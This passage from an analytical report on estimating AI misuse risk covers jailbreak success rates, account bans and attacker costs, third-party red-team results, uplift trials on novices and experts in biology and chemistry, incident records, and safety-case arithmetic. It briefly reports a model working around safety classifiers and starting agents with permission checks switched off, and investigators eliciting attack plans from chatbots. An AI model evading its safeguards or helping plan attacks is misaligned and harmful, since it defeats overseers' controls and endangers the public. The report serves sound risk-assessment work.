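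Attackers who need several answers are even less likely to succeed. If a plan requires three answers, each with a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of getting any one of them before a ban is 16.8%, and the chance of getting all three is 16.8% cubed, or about 0.5%.

A banned attacker may open another account, in which case the ban is mainly a cost. If c is the cost of an attempt and A the cost of an account, the average cost of one success is

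c/p + A × [1 + b × (1 - p)/p].

The second term counts the first account plus one replacement for every ban. Suppose an attempt costs one cent and an account $20. With p = 1%, a success takes an average of 100 attempts and about six accounts, for a total cost of $120. With p = 0.01%, it takes about 500 accounts, and the total rises to $10,100. Without bans, the totals would be $21 and $120. Bans add less to the cost if the attacker can get accounts cheaply, and more if the provider recognizes a returning customer.

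Rate limits slow the attacker down. At 100 attempts a day, an answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries takes 100 days on average. The provider may notice the attempts or improve the safeguards in the meantime.

The ban rate in these examples is invented, and real rates are hard to find. Anthropic (2026) describes malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but these can't show what share of failed attempts leads to a ban, because they include only the cases it caught.

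### Robustness in hours, prompts and techniques

Anthropic reports the strength of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards mainly in terms of how much effort testers put in and what they got from it. Three of the tests came from outside companies.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
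| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, automated attacker | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |
| Anthropic, automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per task | About as robust as Fable 5 |

The result from 10a Labs is the easiest to convert into a probability. If the prompts were a random sample, zero successes in 6,700 would mean an average success probability of at most about 0.045%. A million prompts of the same kind could still produce 450 successes. This is only a rough guide because people who write prompts by hand learn from earlier replies.

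Gray Swan's result is a share of goals, like an attack success rate. Two successes out of 200 are compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%. Zero successes on the 100 harmful questions are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts per question, so nobody can compare the result with an ASR@N from another test.

Anthropic's automated attacker had to complete a task in a simulated computer system, such as stealing data. A program checked whether it had succeeded, which avoids many of the errors judges make when reading answers. The 400 calls are not 400 separate attempts, because the attacker learns when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The description mentions no bans. If 5% of failures led to a ban, a real attacker would lose about 20 accounts over 400 failures, so in this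 respect the test is harsher than actual use.

Expert hours measure the work of finding an effective query, which an elicitation probability leaves out. A specialist may need months to find a query that works 90% of the time, while anyone could write one that works 1% of the time. Once somebody publishes the more effective query, the difficulty of finding it no longer protects the model.

Hours without a success also give less assurance than they may seem to. If successes came at a constant average rate, 74 hours without one would be compatible with an average of one every 25 hours. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic ran a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours in which nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different tasks). By the same calculation, outsiders with similar skills might still find one about every 330 hours, and far more people can look for one after launch.

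Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic's review found that one was a permitted use and that six others had produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The number of successes is 11, four or zero, depending on whether one counts the testers' reports, working exploits, or exploits that Fable 5.1 produced alone. The four exploits matter to a potential victim whichever model finished them, though Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided.

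A similar disagreement followed the launch of Fable 5. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The security company 0DIN counts how many jailbreaks from its catalogue work on each model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early, and 0DIN expects that number to rise. Such a count can show progress against known techniques, but a technique that works once in 1,000 tries may count as much as one that always works.

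Anthropic has also proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Reliability affects the score only indirectly. For example, a jailbreak scores lower if it produces many useless answers that only an expert could sort out.

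A jailbreak's severity can change greatly even if its elicitation probability stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would be severe. Today it would score zero for severity, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the highest level on the scale. It made the same statement about Fable 5.1. These statements do not rule out many narrower jailbreaks.

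Anthropic published its summary of the Gumbel-tail research in 2025, but its results for Fable 5.1 on harmful requests and cybersecurity safeguards don't include elicitation probabilities for individual queries or forecasts for larger numbers of queries. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the worst-query risk from them. Anthropic could estimate this risk by repeating the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment with the safeguards switched on, and could publish the distribution of the results.

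### How many users are trying

An attacker's chance of success doesn't show how often a service gives dangerous answers, because most users never ask for one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, consider a whole population of users, a fraction η of whom are adversarial. If attackers succeed at a rate a, and other users get answers that count as violations at a rate h, the overall rate is

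η × a + (1 - η) × h.

Wang and colleagues treat h as negligible, so the overall rate is about η × a. In their tests, an automated attacker succeeded against a small Llama model 5% to 25% of the time. If one user in 1,000 is adversarial, the overall rate is 0.005% to 0.025%. Measuring such a rate from random traffic, with a standard error of 10% of the rate, would take 400,000 to 2 million queries.

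Wang and colleagues use a form of multilevel splitting, based on a judge model's internal activations, to reduce that number. Their estimates differed by an average of 2.6% from reference values that were themselves uncertain by about 28%. Each reference value was the measured attack success rate multiplied by η. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can reproduce this product, but not whether the product describes real users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model user behavior, partly because public collections of harmful requests are too small and narrow.

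Leaving out harmless users is a simplification that could matter a great deal in practice. With η = 0.1% and a = 10%, attackers contribute 0.01% to the overall rate. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 answers to harmless users, those users contribute almost as much, and about half of the apparent violations are false alarms.

The other is treating a share of users as a share of queries. Attackers who keep trying send more queries than other people. If one user in 1,000 is adversarial and sends 50 times as many queries as an ordinary user, attackers account for 4.8% of all queries. If 10% of their queries succeed, the overall success rate would be 0.48%, almost 50 times the figure based on the number of users. Bans and rate limits would lower it.

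The mix of users also limits how strict the safeguards can be. Suppose attackers send 0.1% of queries, and a classifier flags 99% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. Then only about one in six flagged queries comes from an attacker. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers, so it has to allow attackers some failed attempts too.

Wrongly blocking a query does less harm than wrongly closing an account, so a provider can accept more mistakes when blocking queries. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

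A provider can avoid guessing η by measuring violations in real traffic. Anthropic reports one such rate for internal use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, or started other agents with permission checks switched off. This rate measures the model's own conduct, not misuse by customers, and includes only cases the monitoring detected.

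Even an accurate violation rate among customers would not show how often attackers succeed. A rate of 0.01% could mean that attackers send 0.1% of the queries and succeed 10% of the time, or that they send 0.01% and always succeed. In the second case the safeguards have failed completely, and the rate is low only because few people are trying.

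## From a harmful answer to real misuse: trials with people and incident records

A model's dangerous answer leads to harm only if it is correct, tells the attacker something new, and reaches someone able to act on it. An elicitation probability estimates how likely the model is to give such an answer, not what happens afterwards. Evidence about what happens afterwards comes mainly from experiments in which people attempt tasks with and without a model, and from records of crimes and plots.

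### The chain from answer to harm

Suppose N people a year intend to cause a certain kind of harm and ask a model for help. The expected number who succeed because of the model is

N × a × s × c × u × h,

where each letter is the probability of one step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

- a: the model answers
- s: the safeguards do not stop the answer
- c: the answer is correct and complete
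- u: it adds to what the person could have found anyway
- h: the person can and does act on it.

With the invented values N = 1,000, a = 10%, s = 20%, c = 30%, u = 10% and h = 1%, the result is 0.006 successes a year, or about one every 170 years. Even a model that always answered would raise this only tenfold, to 0.06 a year or about one every 17 years, because the probability of answering can rise only from 10% to 100%.

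The same limit applies to retries. At 10% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one answer, and another 80 attempts add only 12 points. At 0.01% per attempt, 1,000 attempts raise the chance to 9.5%, about 950 times the chance from a single attempt. Forecasts of repeated attempts therefore matter most for models that almost always refuse.

The ceiling of ten assumes that the attacker needs one answer and that the other factors stay the same. If a plan needs five separate answers, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of getting all five with one attempt at each is 0.001%, and a model that always answered would increase it 100,000-fold. The other factors can also change. Someone who sends thousands of queries is probably more determined than someone who gives up after three, and a model known to answer might attract more people.

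An attacker must also recognize the right answer. After many attempts, a novice may have several conflicting sets of instructions and no way to choose between them. Anthropic observed in its tests of Mythos 5.1 that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

### Novices in a laboratory

Randomized trials can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with their other resources alone. Researchers assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Many trials use models with the safeguards off, so they measure what people can do once they have an answer and leave out how hard it is to get one.

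By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with the research organization Active Site. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these people, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use the internet without AI.

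The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the effect of the models might have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

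Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the easiest of the three central tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that using a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

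Some obstacles came from the models' answers and others from the lab work itself. For one task, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more did not do better.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and a real attacker would have to obtain both. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but was too small to give a statistically significant result.

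### Biology questions and written plans

Models help novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

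Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so those results depend on a very small sample. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did the other tasks. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some of what a model can do does not carry over into its user's answers.

Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, even with the safeguards on. For questions like these, the chance of getting an answer was already so high that jailbreaks could not have raised it much. Safeguards that block more specific requests for help with a weapon may still matter.

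Trials of attack planning come closer to real misuse. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), early trials by OpenAI, with 100 participants, and by the research organization RAND found no statistically significant benefit from using 2023 models to plan biological attacks.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at Amazon, in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using a pre-release model or ordinary internet search. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

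To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

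In the chemical results, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet the plans people produced showed no material uplift. A judge could therefore count most of the answers as successes even if they barely improved people's plans. But the standard for material uplift was strict, and Gupta and colleagues report significance tests without confidence intervals, so a smaller benefit is possible. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings of their chance of success are expert opinion.

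### Trials by other model developers

Anthropic has run planning trials since at least 2025. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave one group Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

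Later trials involved people with more training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete procedure for making a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such errors, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

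None of the 12 people produced a complete procedure, but with a group this small, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect written procedure, carrying it out would remain a large step, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. In a biological trial, five teams of three planned attacks with the model. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The trial had no comparison group, so the uplift reported is only the teams' impression.

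A harmless exercise suggests how much a model could help people who already have some training. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three teams with one. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher. With so few teams, the ranking can easily change. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, recommends larger tests with people and independent risk assessments.

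The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another small trial, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Some used a pre-launch version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, another open model. The trial covered only one pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant.

| Trial | Models and safeguards | People | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | 153 novices | Internet without AI |
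| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Several models of early to mid-2025, safeguards on | 57 novices | Internet without AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pre-release model, before the later changes | 527 people with limited training | Internet search |
| Anthropic, virus procedure | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6; Mythos safeguards off | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet only |
| Anthropic, chemical planning | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off | 10 PhD chemists | Internet only |
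| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pre-launch version of Beam | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 |

The uplift a trial measures depends on its comparison group. If people can already get the same help from an open model, one more model adds little, even if it never refuses. But the combined effect of all models could be large. Anthropic measured uplift for Mythos Preview relative to the tools available in 2023, which keeps the baseline fixed as other models improve. The Beam comparison instead measures how much a release adds to the models people already have.

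### Crimes and plots on record

Trials cannot show how many people try to misuse a model. Incident records provide some evidence of this, but they seldom show whether the model made a difference. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In one, Canadian police allege that a teenager in Montreal used AI while possibly planning a school attack, but few details are public.

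It is often unclear how the suspects got their answers. ICCT cites research showing that extremists share tips on jailbreaking chatbots, and a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 models gave helpful responses to terrorism-related prompts. Some attackers may therefore not need a jailbreak, particularly if each request looks harmless on its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm. Five of its cases concern biological research, and Anthropic banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. At least some of this research could also have helped develop vaccines and treatments, so the requests do not prove intent to cause harm.

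WDBO reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's older models mostly targeted content that might help novices. A trained biologist could have asked more advanced questions without defeating the safeguards. None of the cases in the report involved the newer Fable or Mythos models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that government investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The tests, run in May, took less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). They show that the four services could be made to answer, but not that the plans would have worked or were better than what the investigators could find elsewhere.

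Incident records undercount both attempts and harm. A provider can report only what it detects on its own service, and use of an open model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider. Police may never find a suspect's conversations, or may keep them secret before a trial. A failed attempt may also be mistaken for curiosity.

Many cases came to light because a safeguard worked. In Florida, for example, OpenAI's systems flagged a man's detailed plans to kidnap and kill a former girlfriend, and police arrested him, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua in *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026). The case shows that people tell chatbots about violent plans, but not that ChatGPT made the man more capable of carrying them out.

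A count of plots involving AI can also overstate its effect, because some suspects would have done the same with a search engine. For the rarest and worst attacks, a record with no incidents is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If such attacks happened at a constant average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

### Putting the pieces into a risk estimate

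A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a calculation for such an argument. The developer first estimates the risk without the AI system and the risk with an unprotected version. It then tests how long people need to get around the safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Finally, it subtracts the risk without the system from the risk with the protected system.

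An elicitation probability can help estimate how long an attacker needs to succeed. If a known query works 1% of the time and each attempt takes two minutes, the first success takes an average of 200 minutes. Bans, rate limits and the time needed to find the query add to this. The developer must then judge how many attackers would give up before succeeding, which sampling from a model cannot show.

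Here is an invented example. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed without AI. Suppose an unprotected model multiplies their success rate by 1.42, the estimate by Hong and colleagues for a typical laboratory task, and that safeguards keep all but 20% of attackers from getting this help. The success rate with the protected model is then

1% + 20% × 0.42% = 1.084%,

so the model adds 0.084 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards failed completely, it would add 0.42.

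The uplift estimate is much less certain than this suggests. With the safeguards still working, replacing 1.42 with the ends of its interval, 0.74 and 2.62, gives a range from 0.05 fewer attacks a year to 0.32 more. More precise measurements of how often the model answers would not narrow this range. There is also little reason to expect the ratio from a single laboratory task to hold for a complete attack.

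The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to connect trial results to real risk by asking forecasters what would follow if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that models multiplied success by five. The forecasters associated this result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, but the estimate is a judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against.

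| Input to the estimate | Main source of evidence | What an elicitation probability can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who try | Threat reports and police records | Nothing |
| Chance that the model answers | Repeated sampling | A direct estimate for the tested queries |
| Chance that safeguards fail | Tests of the complete product | A direct estimate, if the test includes the safeguards |
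| Chance that the answer is correct | Expert grading | An estimate, if the judge checks correctness |
| Improvement over other sources | Trials with a comparison group | Nothing |
| Chance that the person acts successfully | Laboratory trials and past attacks | Nothing |

Anthropic's published argument is less numerical. In its Risk Report, Anthropic considers evidence about how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are and how it deals with them. For Mythos 5.1, it judges the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible" with its protections in place. Such arguments also depend on the safeguards covering all traffic, and they did not cover the contractor chats that The Next Web described.

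### Whether one answer is enough

Even a very small probability can matter when the harm is catastrophic. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its yearly probability by one in 100,000 adds ten expected deaths a year. One success can also help many attackers, because anyone who gets a correct answer can publish it. Others can then use that answer without querying the model, however rarely the model produces one.

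This reasoning applies to answers that make an attack more likely, but many successes in elicitation tests may not do that. Some questions in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment can be answered with a textbook fact, and an attacker who gets that fact on the thousandth attempt may be no better off than if they had searched for it.

People disagree about how much written information can achieve without hands-on training. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the difficulty of acquiring practical skills. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can overcome practical obstacles, which is a reason to take written instructions seriously. It is not evidence of uplift from a model, because he built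 the bomb before today's chatbots existed.

How much a single answer helps depends on what the person still lacks. In Anthropic's virus trial, an error at any of the 18 critical points would make the procedure fail. Correcting one of four errors would leave the procedure unworkable, while correcting the only error could make it work. An answer with the same elicitation probability could therefore be useless to a novice but let a specialist who lacks only that step complete the procedure.
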